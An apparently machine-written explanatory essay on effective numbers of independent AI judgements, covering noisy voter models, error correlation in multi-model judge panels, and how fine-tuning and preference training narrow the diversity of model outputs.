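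A single document that everyone reads has a different effect, because it always favors the same answer. Suppose a million instances on a complete network each copy a random peer at rate 1, choose between two answers by coin toss at rate 0.02, and adopt the document's answer at rate 0.02. Fewer than 2% of updates come from the document. But if we trace an instance's answer back through the copies that produced it, the chain is as likely to end at the document as at a coin toss. Half the instances therefore hold the document's answer because their chains end at the document, and half of the rest hold it by chance, for a total of three quarters.

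What this does to the effective number depends on what varies:

- If we watch one question over time, the document never changes. The share of instances that agree with it stays very close to 75%, and the million instances count as about 38,500.
- If we compare questions, and the document answers yes to half of them, the share of yes is about 75% on some questions and 25% on others. The correlation is 0.25, and the million instances count as 4.

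Cutting every link between the instances would raise the 38,500 to a million but leave the 4 unchanged. Copying doesn't change the document's influence here, because a peer's answer also traces back to either the document or a coin flip.

### When copying is not proportional

In the models so far, a node's copying rate is proportional to the share of its neighbours that disagree with it. Artime and colleagues also studied a version in which the rate is proportional to that share raised to a power α. With α = 2, a node switches only if two randomly chosen neighbours both disagree with it. An AI instance might behave like this if it ignored a lone dissenter but gave way to several.

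This small change removes one of the model's main features. With proportional copying, the critical noise is h/N, so a large population almost never forms a lasting majority. For α above 1, the critical noise in a large complete network is instead

a_c = h(α − 1) / 2^α,

which does not depend on N. At α = 2 it is h/4. For α below 1, a large population has no critical noise and stays near an even split.

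Suppose there are a million instances with a = 0.1 and h = 1. With proportional copying on a complete network, they count as about 167,000 independent instances, and the share answering yes rarely differs from 50% by more than a quarter of a percentage point. With α = 2, we calculate that the share settles by chance at either 89% or 11%, and a later switch is extremely unlikely in a population this large. Over many separate runs, the million instances then count as only 1.7, and adding more does not raise that number.

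Reluctance to change can also produce lasting majorities. In a second variant that Artime and colleagues studied, a node becomes less likely to copy the longer it has kept its state. A population of any size then forms a lasting majority if fewer than about 7.6% of updates are random. An instance whose context contains its own earlier answers might similarly become less likely to change its answer.

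### Why a snapshot cannot separate copying from a common cause

Suppose we see only how many of N instances say yes at one moment. We can work out what copying predicts on a complete network with ordinary, proportional copying. If n instances say yes, the number rises to n + 1 at rate

(N − n) × (a + hn/N),

and falls back from n + 1 to n at rate

(n + 1) × (a + h(N − n − 1)/N).

(This counts a node among its own neighbours, which makes no real difference in a large population.) The number changes by only one at a time, so in the long run it must cross each gap equally often in both directions. Writing A for aN/h, we get

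P(n + 1) / P(n) = [(N − n) / (n + 1)] × [(A + n) / (A + N − n − 1)].

These ratios define the *beta-binomial distribution* with both parameters equal to A. *Mean First Passage Time of the Symmetric Noisy Voter Model* (2025) gives the same result for any finite population, including the case where random changes favour one state and the two parameters differ. At A = 1 the distribution is flat, which is the critical noise a = h/N again. The correlation between two instances is

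**ρ = 1 / (2A + 1) = h / (2aN + h).**

The beta-binomial distribution can also arise without any interaction between instances. If one number p is drawn from a beta distribution with both parameters equal to A, and every instance independently says yes with probability p, the number of yes answers has exactly the same distribution. Here p is a common cause, which might reflect how the wording of a question affects a model whose weights all the instances share.

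For example, 1,000 instances with ρ = 0.05 have A = 9.5. They might copy one another about 53 times for every coin toss, or they might never interact but share a p that usually lies between 28% and 72%. They count as 19.6 independent instances in both cases.

Knowing which instances said yes does not help, because in both populations every group of n instances is equally likely to be the group that did. More snapshots do not help either if each comes from a new question or from so much later that the earlier state no longer matters.

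A snapshot contains more information when the network is sparse and we know its links, since copying makes linked instances agree more often than unlinked ones. But linked instances may also agree because they have similar roles or read similar documents. Pymar and Rivera prove that on many well-connected networks with roughly equal degrees, the distribution of the share of 1s approaches a bell curve as the population grows, as long as the noise is well above 1/N. Many other processes also produce bell curves, so the histogram alone is even less informative on these networks.

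Researchers have had this dispute about human voters. According to Mori and colleagues, earlier researchers found that turnout in French elections was correlated over long distances. Those researchers attributed this to a stable "cultural field" that differs between places, and argued that social influence would not produce the narrow, single-peaked distribution in the data. Mori and colleagues examined ten US presidential elections in 3,105 counties. After removing national swings, they separated each county's long-run average from its deviations in particular years. Deviations in the closest pairs of counties had a correlation of 83%, higher than the correlation between their long-run averages.

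A fixed field cannot explain deviations that move together, but the paper's voter model can produce them while keeping the distribution narrow. This does not rule out common causes that change between elections. A local recession or a candidate who is popular in one region could also move neighbouring counties together.

### What can separate them

The most direct test is still to cut the links, which removes the correlation that proportional copying creates but leaves a shared p unaffected.

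The test is harder to interpret when the two routes work together. Suppose that instances adopt a peer's answer 10% more readily if it is yes, but their own random changes favour neither answer. With h = 1 and a = 0.01, we calculate that 91% of a large population ends up saying yes. If the favoured answer differs from question to question, a million such instances count as about 1.5. Cutting the links makes them independent again, which would suggest that copying caused the agreement. But the instances lean the same way only because they share a preference, which could come from their weights.

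Another test is to change the size of the population. At fixed rates, the correlation from copying falls roughly as 1/N, while the correlation from a common cause stays the same. With 10,000 instances instead of the 1,000 in the example above, the population counts as 187 if the instances copy one another, but still only as 20 if they share a p. The researcher has to run a larger or smaller population, because the correlation within a sample of 100 from the original 1,000 is the same as in the whole population.

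Real populations may follow neither pattern. Mori and colleagues report that the variance of turnout in the French data fell as N to the power −3/4, where N is the number of voters. A thousand times as many voters therefore had about 178 times the effective number, instead of 1,000 times or no increase.

Records over time can help if nobody can intervene. On uneven networks, the correlation between present and later shares of yes has a slow component, which decays at rate 2a, and a fast one, which decays at rate 2a + h. At a = 0.01 and h = 1, the slow component lasts about 50 rounds and the fast one about a single round, so an observer must record the share very often to see both. The fit that gave Carro and colleagues their estimate of κ also recovered a and h, as 0.0099 and 0.94. The variance alone would not have been enough, because different combinations of a, h and κ give the same variance.

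The simulated runs were 200,000 time steps long, far longer than most records of AI instances would be. The method also assumes that instances copy each other. If they never interact and keep giving fresh answers with a fixed shared p, the correlation drops at once to a constant level and stays there. But if p drifts, the correlation decays at the rate p drifts, which could look like the slow component of copying. Records of individual instances are better evidence, because an instance that copies will tend to switch to an answer it has just read.

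### A factor and a ceiling

Copying and common causes also differ in how much they can shrink a very large population. If the noise and copying rates are fixed and κ stays bounded, proportional copying on networks with otherwise random links divides N by a *factor*. At a = 0.1 and h = 1, the strong-noise formula of Carro and colleagues gives a factor of 26.5 for the two-degree network. One million instances then count as about 37,700, and a hundred million count as a hundred times more. (The more accurate method of Peralta and colleagues gives a factor of 18.9, which leaves about 52,800.)

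If a common cause gives instances a fixed correlation ρ, they count as at most 1/ρ independent instances, however many there are. Bay and Yearick estimated a correlation of 0.40 across problems for one small model. With a similar correlation of 0.39, a million instances would count as 2.6, and so would a hundred million.

These figures describe different sources of variation, so both can be true of the same million instances. The 37,700 describes how much the share of yes answers fluctuates over time on one question when every random change is an independent coin toss. The 2.6 describes how the average varies from one question to the next.

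We can combine the two by replacing each coin toss with a fresh answer from the model. Let r be the correlation between two fresh answers across questions, and let m be the probability that two instances' answers trace back to the same fresh answer. If they do, the answers match, and otherwise their correlation is r. The total correlation is therefore

**ρ = m + (1 − m)r.**

In the example, m is about 0.000026 and r is 0.39. The million instances count as 2.564 instances across questions, whether or not they copy one another. Cutting the links would do almost nothing to make the majority right about more questions. Copying matters for this purpose only when m is not tiny compared with r, as in a small team or a population close to its critical noise.

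### What the voter model assumes

Some departures from the model change its results little. *Analytical and numerical study of the non-linear noisy voter model* (2018) lets random changes favour one state, at rates a₀ towards 1 and a₁ towards 0. If copying is proportional, this only moves the average share of 1s to a₀/(a₀ + a₁). According to Artime and colleagues, differences in how noisy instances are or how readily they copy shift the critical noise, but it still falls as 1/N.

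Copying that favours one state matters much more, as the 91% majority above shows. The direction of influence also matters when copying is biased in this way. Sood and colleagues calculated the chance that a slightly favoured state, starting at a single node, takes over a whole network when there is no noise. This chance is proportional to the node's degree in the voter model and inversely proportional to it in the invasion process. A persuasive error would therefore spread best from a widely read author in the voter model, but from a node with few contacts in the invasion process.

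The table lists the model's main assumptions. Experiments with networks of language-model agents can test several of them.

| Assumption | What would break it among AI instances | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two states | Instances write open-ended answers, or blend two answers into a new one | If instances copy whole answers, we can still compare one answer with all the others combined. Blending falls outside the model. |
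| Linear copying: the rate is proportional to the share of neighbours that disagree | Instances ignore a lone dissenter but follow a majority, or stick to answers already in their context | A majority can last at any population size, so copying imposes a ceiling instead of a factor |
| Independent noise | Instances share weights, fine-tuning, prompts or retrieved documents, so their fresh answers are correlated | The effective number across questions cannot exceed 1/r |
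| No preferred answer | Training makes one answer more likely, or more convincing to other instances | A preference in fresh answers shifts the average. A small preference in copying can produce a large majority. |
| Fixed links | A feed promotes popular posts, orchestrators start and stop subagents, or instances choose sources they agree with | The effective size changes over time. Promoting popular authors lowers it, while like-minded groups can keep disagreement alive. |

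## How many independent judgements separate models give

When different models answer the same questions without seeing one another's answers, any correlation between their errors must come from common causes, such as similar training data or a misleading question, rather than from copying. Studies of separate models therefore estimate r, the correlation between fresh answers across questions.

Most of these studies use panels of *judges*, which are models that evaluate a text or another model's answer. Developers combine judges from several companies, hoping they will make different mistakes. These judges should be more independent of each other than instances of one model, which also share the same weights.

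### Nine judges from seven companies

Kohli gave nine models 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence in each pair entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority label as the correct answer. A third of the pairs had low human disagreement, a third medium and a third high, so many were hard. Individual models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs.

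The mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Five judges are equivalent to 1.96, and adding more judges with the same mean correlation could never raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Kohli repeated the test on three other sets of 1,000 items:

| Task | Mean error correlation | Effective number | Majority vote | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
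|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (MNLI) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the better explanation (AlphaNLI) | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better response (RewardBench) | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the main dataset, the vote scored 22 points below the prediction for independent judges and about the same as the best judge. On the other datasets, the best judge beat the vote. We can only identify the best judge if we have the correct answers. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly helped.

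Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their judgements. The three most correlated pairs were all models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. Two models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for models from different companies.

The effective number is based on the mean correlation across 36 pairs of judges, even though the individual correlations range from 0.16 to 0.60. Kohli therefore checked it with a method that uses the whole table of correlations. The table's largest eigenvalue measures how strongly the judges' errors follow their main shared pattern. It would be 1 if the judges were independent and 9 if they always erred together. It was 4.17, and dividing the number of judges, 9, by 4.17 gives an effective number of 2.16.

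This check could only have lowered the estimate, because the largest eigenvalue can't be below 1 + 8 × 0.391, or 4.13. The close match means that all nine judges follow the common pattern to a similar degree, though some pairs may still be more alike than others.

### Hard questions and disputed labels

Some items are harder than others, and this alone is enough to make judges' errors coincide. Kohli allowed for this when predicting the accuracy of independent judges. Kohli sorted the items into three groups by human disagreement and estimated, within each group, how often each judge gives each answer for each correct label. A simulation then drew every judge's vote independently from these rates, 10,000 times per item.

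Allowing for difficulty in this way explained only 6.8% of the 22-point shortfall. Using ten groups instead of three raised that to 13.5% overall, and to at most about a third on any of the three datasets with human labels. In a related test, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar human disagreement. This reduced the mean correlation from 0.391 to 0.060, a level at which nine judges would count as 6.1 independent judges.

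However, human disagreement is only a rough guide to what models find hard. If a question is easy for people but misleads all nine models, these tests count the result as correlated error rather than difficulty. That is reasonable here, because whatever misleads all the models is a common cause that adding more of the same models will not remove.

Disputed labels are a more serious problem. If the majority label is wrong, all the judges that answer correctly are marked wrong together. In a simplified version of the task with two possible answers, if a quarter of the labels were wrong and the judges were independent and right 84% of the time, their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.39. Their majority would match the labels about 75% of the time, close to the actual 72%. So the main result alone can't rule out wrong labels as the explanation.

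Two other results make it unlikely that disputed labels explain all of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still counted as only 2.67 independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.30. The correlation was also higher on RewardBench, which does not take its answers from a vote among annotators, than on the main dataset. Disputed labels probably do explain some of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, since 36 of them came from the third of items with the most human disagreement.

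Kohli also estimated effective numbers for people: 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 on the three datasets with human labels, roughly twice the models' figures. These do not describe actual panels, because Kohli drew ten labels for each item from the pool of 100. The labels for any one item are therefore independent, and the figures don't measure whether particular people share habits. The correct answer is also defined as the annotators' own majority label, so the annotators can never all be wrong about an item, as the nine models can. This limits the correlation between the annotators' errors. The factor of two is therefore probably too large.

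### Why some panels help more than others

A panel with nearly the same effective number can be much more useful. In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), seven models checked 12,726 artificial product listings in four languages. They judged whether the text supported a stated attribute (for example, that a laptop stand is silver), contradicted it, or did neither. Each model used three prompts, which made 21 configurations.

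The mean error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 configurations give the equivalent of about 2.6 independent judgements. The correlation was 0.53 between two prompts for the same model and 0.34 between different models. Rewording the prompt therefore adds some diversity, but less than changing the model. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

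The full panel was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 88.0% for the average configuration and 92.1% for the best one. Kohli's main panel also beat its average member by 4.5 points, but it only matched its best member.

The effective number can't explain this difference, because it depends on how much the judges' success rate varies between questions, while a vote fails only on questions that most judges get wrong. Suppose we give two tests to a large panel whose members are right 80% of the time on average:

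- On one test, every judge is sure to be right on half the questions and has a 60% chance on the rest.
- On the other, every judge has a 90% chance on four questions in five and a 40% chance on the rest.

The error correlation is 0.25 on both tests, so the panel counts as 4 independent judgements on each. Yet its majority is right on every question in one test and only 80% in the other. The majority was wrong on 28% of items in Kohli's main test and on about 5% of the product listings.

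Part of the product panel's advantage is circular. Each listing had an intended label, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without review if the panel's majority vote matched it. This happened for 88.9% of listings, and the panel is right about all of them by definition. An expert audited 400 of these listings and rejected 12 labels, none of them from the 100 listings on which the judges were unanimous.

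Correcting for the errors found in the audit lowers the panel's accuracy to about 93%. By our calculation, the best single judge would overtake the panel only if it were right on about three quarters of the listings where the majority and the accepted label were both wrong. The panel probably beats every member, but by less than the reported three points.

In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) had a larger panel of 13 open models score responses on three benchmarks. The mean correlation between judges was 0.49 on two benchmarks and 0.71 on the third. These are correlations between scores, so they include agreement between judges who are both right and overstate how correlated the judges' errors are.

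Acharya and colleagues link the correlation of 0.71 between two judges' scores to GPT-4 having supplied that benchmark's reference labels. But the labels aren't used to calculate that correlation, and greater differences in quality among the responses would also raise it.

On two of the benchmarks, they also measured how correlated judges were in whether their scores fell near the reference score, which is closer to error correlation. This correlation was between 0.45 and 0.53, including on the benchmark with the 0.71 figure, which makes 13 judges worth about 1.8 to 2.0 independent judges. Consistent with this, the panels' error fell sharply from one judge to three and then levelled off.

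Small panels can still protect against a single judge that fails completely. One small model returned unusable output for 33% of the prompts on one benchmark. When Acharya and colleagues replaced 30% of scores with random extremes, a three-judge panel had 19% less error if it combined scores with a kind of median instead of the mean. The effective number does not reflect this benefit, because it describes errors that judges share.

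### The same wrong answer

Models can also choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They asked how often two models agree when both are wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
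|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Chance agreement is lower on the Hugging Face leaderboard because most of its questions have ten options, while those on Helm have four. Both baselines assume that every wrong option is equally attractive, which is rarely true of a well-written test. If three quarters of wrong answers on Helm went to one tempting option, two models that chose independently would agree on 59% of the questions they both got wrong. Agreement above chance therefore does not prove that the models have inherited the same flaws.

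The rate at which two models agree when both err cannot be converted into an effective number of independent judgements. Two models might always choose the same wrong option when both err, yet err together no more often than independent models would.

The differences between pairs are more informative, because every pair was tested on much the same questions. On both leaderboards, agreement was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between models with the same architecture, where Kim and colleagues had that information, and it increased with accuracy. According to their regression, when two Helm models of average accuracy from different companies both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%.

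One possible reason is that better models make fewer careless mistakes, so their remaining errors are concentrated on questions with a convincing wrong answer. Similar training could also produce this pattern.

Different brand names seem to be weak evidence that models judge independently. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

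Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each pick one of 20 models at random to rank applicants, and interview the top quarter. If employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When the models ranked them, about 20% got no interview. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates whom any good screening method would reject, so shared error may not explain the whole increase.

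### Good and bad proposals

A single average correlation can also mislead when judges approve or reject proposals, because their mistakes may be correlated to different degrees when they reject good proposals and when they approve bad ones.

Suppose nine judges each approve 75% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones. They decide independently about good proposals but always agree about bad ones. All nine approve a good proposal only 7.5% of the time (0.75⁹), but they approve a bad one 25% of the time, so unanimous approval is more than three times as likely for a bad proposal as for a good one. If exactly eight approve, the proposal must be good. The panel is equivalent to nine independent judges on good proposals but only one on bad ones. Averaging these two numbers would hide how misleading unanimous approval can be.

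Li and Hai (2026) developed this argument in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* and tested it with 28 models. The models approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions.

Li and Hai assume that each judge forms a hidden score and approves an item if the score passes a cutoff. They report the correlation between these hidden scores, called the *latent* correlation, which averaged 0.58 for good items and 0.60 for bad ones among open models from different families. Latent correlations are larger than ordinary ones. For two judges who are each right 80% of the time, we calculate that a latent correlation of 0.58 corresponds to an ordinary error correlation of about 0.35, close to the figures from Kohli and from Scarinci and colleagues.

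The two averages are nearly equal, so models did not generally fail together more on bad items than on good ones. But individual pairs differed, and these differences affected how committees performed. A statistical model that used a separate correlation for every pair explained 96.7% of the variation in committees' losses on new items. One that used each committee's average correlation, calculated separately for good and bad items, explained 90.6%, and one that assumed independence explained 84.0%.

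Knowing the correlations helped in deciding how many approvals to require, but knowing how much loss each mistake causes helped more. Choosing a threshold to fit those losses reduced the average loss from 60.3 units with a simple majority to 52.5, even with the false assumption that the judgements were independent. Taking the correlations into account reduced it by another 1.7 units.

Larger committees helped little. According to Li and Hai's formula, a committee of unlimited size would still be wrong about 13% of the time if its members were each right 80% of the time and had a latent correlation of 0.58. When Li and Hai enlarged actual committees from 3 models to 25, the loss fell by 11% to 21% on three tasks but rose slightly on mathematics, where many of the small models were close to guessing.

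### Three models that nearly always say "buy"

The most extreme result comes from live trading. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek separately for daily calls on 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November 2026. In the 177 cases where each model's call was buy or sell and the outcome about a month later was known, the error correlation was 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, while independent models with the same average accuracy were predicted to reach 64.9%.

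But almost all of these cases were unanimous buys. When three models all output "buy", they are either all right or all wrong. Three programs that always printed "buy" would have an error correlation of 1, even if their makers had nothing in common. The 0.96 therefore reflects a shared lean towards buying and does not show that the models analyse companies in the same way.

Zhang left out days with a hold recommendation from any of the three models, which also removed most of the disagreement between them. Sells made up 27.5% of all DeepSeek's calls and only 1.8% of Claude's, but hardly any of DeepSeek's sells were in the cases that remained. Many of those 177 cases also cover overlapping periods for the same few stocks, so they provide much less evidence than 177 separate events would.

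Even so, the result matters to anyone who trades on such a panel. Three similar recommendations to buy provided little more information than one.

### Comparing the measurements

The panels differ in size, so the ceiling, 1/ρ, is the easiest figure to compare. For Li and Hai, the table uses our conversion to ordinary correlations.

| Study | What is correlated | Correlation | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
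| Kohli | Errors on four tasks | 0.33 to 0.44 | 2.3 to 3.0 |
| Scarinci and colleagues | Errors on product listings | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| Acharya and colleagues | Whether scores fall near the reference | 0.45 to 0.53 | 1.9 to 2.2 |
| Li and Hai | Errors, separately for good and bad items | about 0.35 to 0.37 | 2.7 to 2.8 |
| Zhang | Errors in trading calls | 0.96 | 1.04 |

Except for the trading calls, the ceilings all lie between about 2 and 3, even though the tasks differ and the measures partly differ. Each ceiling applies only to questions like those in its test, because the correlation depends on the mix of easy and hard questions.

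Many of the models in these studies are no longer current, but the limited evidence available suggests that newer ones are not more independent. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models make more similar errors, which suggests that models become less independent as they improve. Li and Hai's panel included eight more recent commercial models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On bad items, the commercial models' latent correlation averaged 0.78 for questions about misconceptions and 0.90 for factual claims, compared with 0.60 for the open models across all tasks. The two commercial averages come from only ten and three pairs of models, respectively, because the method fails when a judge approves or rejects nearly everything.

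It is also unclear whether letting models reason before they answer makes them more independent. In Kohli's panel, written reasoning raised the error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Among Li and Hai's open models, reasoning lowered the latent correlation on all four tasks, though the drop on mathematics could be due to chance. Li and Hai found no clear change for the commercial models.

Using different models is still better than asking one model again. When Li and Hai sampled the same model three times, the median latent correlation between its answers was 1.00, and a majority vote of the three reduced the loss by 0.001 on average. With reasoning, the correlation between repeated answers from the same model fell to 0.80 for five models on factual claims, compared with 0.38 between different models on the same task.

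## What shared fine-tuning and shared retrieval do to diversity

To learn whether shared weights, fine-tuning or documents make instances alike, we need studies that change one of these and keep the others fixed.

The answer also depends on whether we compare wording, opinions or errors. Two instances can express the same opinion in different words, or hold different opinions and still make the same factual error. N_var concerns answers or errors, but many studies measure how similar texts are instead, because this works even when a question has no correct answer. To do this, an *embedding model* turns each text into a vector. The *cosine similarity* of two vectors is close to 1 when the texts have similar meanings and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

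### Personas and mixed models

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, built groups of 2 to 16 agents from three small open models. Some groups used one model and others a mix. The agents in a group had either the same prompt or different personas, such as a mathematician and a careful logician. To measure how varied the agents' written reasoning was, Yang and colleagues used an *effective channel count*, K\*:

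- Embed the n outputs as vectors of length 1 and put their cosine similarities in an n × n table.
- Divide the table by n, so that its eigenvalues λ add up to 1.
- Compute the entropy H = −Σ λ log₂ λ. Then **K\* = 2^H**.

K\* is 1 if all outputs have the same vector, and n if every pair has a similarity of 0. Two outputs with a similarity of 0.9 give eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.05, so K\* is 1.22. K\* differs from N_var because agents that always reach the same answer by different arguments have a high K\*, but their votes count as one.

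On ARC, a set of science questions, groups that took a majority vote had these results:

| Group | K\* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 1.20 | 81.3% |
| One model, different personas | 1.35 | 81.5% |
| Three models, one prompt | 1.25 | 83.8% |
| Three models, different personas | 1.52 | 87.5% |

Personas alone raised K\* about three times as much as mixing models did, but they raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, while mixing models raised it by 2.5. The personas seem to have changed how the agents argued more than which questions they got wrong. K\* tended to rise with accuracy across all the groups, but it is a poor guide to which kind of diversity makes a vote more accurate.

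Yang and colleagues also report that two agents with different models and personas scored 67.7%, against 65.3% for 16 identical agents. When two voters disagree, the vote is tied, and breaking ties at random gives exactly the average accuracy of the two, so the gain can't come from their errors cancelling. Either the individual agents in these pairs were better than those in the group of 16, or the rule for breaking ties favoured correct answers.

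*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) directly measured the correlation between the errors of three personas, a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, that read the same evidence. The correlation was 0.86 between the advocate and the expert, 0.65 between the skeptic and the expert, and 0.52 between the skeptic and the advocate. At the average of these, 0.67, the three personas are equivalent to 1.3 independent ones. On two datasets the correlation between the skeptic and the advocate was only 0.29 and 0.38, but the advocate and the expert could still outvote the skeptic. The personas spoke in turn, so copying may explain part of the correlation.

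### Open-ended answers from different companies

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and it was 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies. Two Qwen models produced the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

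Answers to different requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues describe this as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72. A similarity of 0.71 between two models' answers is therefore weak evidence that the answers express the same ideas.

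Some convergence remains after this correction. Only 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. In the data from Jiang and colleagues, 61% of pairs from the same model exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety.

Counting ideas directly avoids the problem. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. So did 90.2% of the 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 other models. But the river is also a very old human metaphor, and neither group measured how often people would choose it, so we don't know if the models agree with one another more than people would.

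Schaeffer and colleagues also reworded the request in five ways. The most effective wording described the model as a poet known for startling imagery. It raised a measure of how many directions the answers' vectors spread across from 13.8 to 44.8, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The count may have missed some new ideas, because the share of answers that fit no single idea rose from 20% to around 40%. Still, a large change in the vectors is not evidence of an equally large change in ideas.

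### Where training narrows the answers

Jiang and colleagues could not identify the cause of the similarity, because companies keep their training data secret. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from every stage of training. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured diversity as the average cosine distance between answers, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity.

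The base model, which had only learned to predict text, scored 0.32. Two finished models scored 0.12 and 0.11. These were Think, which reasons in writing before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. A measure with the same formula as K\* fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Both models went through three stages, which changed diversity by the following percentages of the base model's level:

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
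|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning: imitating example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Preference training: favouring the better answer of a pair | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning: rewards for correct answers | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity left at the end | 38 | 34 |

Versions that skipped the first two stages kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but they were much less accurate on many tasks.

The Think model learned from the answers of only two other models, while the Instruct model's examples came from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data affect where the narrowing happens. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the number of sources. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, also suggests that the data matter. Llama-3.1-8B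 had a semantic diversity of 0.46 on news summaries after supervised training on Reddit summaries, but 0.07 after training on machine-written labels. Preference training on the Reddit data lowered the 0.46 to between 0.21 and 0.41, depending on the method.

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model's answers more varied as well as less. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models start out more varied than the data they should imitate and others less varied, and that fine-tuning can correct either problem.

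Training can make a model's wording more varied while making its content more alike. It raised a measure of the variety of words in Think's stories from 0.23 to 0.80, but reduced the distance between the stories' meanings from 0.54 to 0.20. On conversations about contested values, the distance between Think's answers fell by 78%, yet a classifier still found more contradiction than agreement among them. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think was expressing several views or was just incoherent. Instruct's answers, by contrast, had become similar in both meaning and stance.

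Making Think answer without its written reasoning did not restore the lost diversity, and it lowered the model's accuracy on mathematics by 18 to 32 percentage points.

### How preference training concentrates probability

In preference training, annotators choose between two answers, and the model learns to give more probability to the kind they choose. A penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting point. In the standard theory, the difference in reward between answers A and B is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator prefers A. The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β), so

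**new odds of A over B = old odds × (annotators' odds)^(1/β).**

Suppose a model starts out giving A and B equally often, and 60% of annotators prefer A, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the model's odds after fine-tuning are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so it gives A about 98% of the time even though 40% of annotators preferred B. Collecting more comparisons does not help, because it only makes the 60% estimate more precise. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) cites work by Slocum and colleagues that found this amplification of dominant preferences.

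According to research summarized in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, annotators also have a *typicality bias*, meaning they tend to favour answers that are already likely under the base model, even among equally correct ones. The most familiar answer, which was already the most likely, therefore also gets a higher reward.

Suppose annotators split 60% to 40% on many contested yes-or-no questions, preferring yes on half of them and no on the other half. If instances reproduced that split, their correlation across questions would be 0.04, and a large population would have an effective number of 25. If they split 98% to 2% instead, the correlation would be 0.93 and the effective number would be 1.07. Real training usually stops before it reaches the theoretical optimum, so the effect should be smaller.

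Raising the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random, only partly reverses this. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, which turns a 98% probability into 88%. When the odds are far more lopsided, the change makes almost no difference. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models that should have chosen evenly among several options returned the same one in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, the odds in favour of one option exceeded a million to one, and a temperature of 2 would only reduce them to about 1,100 to one.

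### When convergence is no loss

If instances converge on the correct answer, a user who wants that answer loses nothing. On grade-school mathematics, Olmo's base model was right on 56% of attempts, and voting across 16 varied attempts raised this to about 80%. Think's 16 answers were nearly identical, but it was right on 93% of attempts, much better than the base model even with voting. Voting added only 0.4 points to Think's accuracy.

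Training can even increase useful variety. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) describes a study by Shypula and colleagues in which preference-tuned models wrote programs that looked more alike but did a wider range of valid things. The range widened mainly because more of the programs worked.

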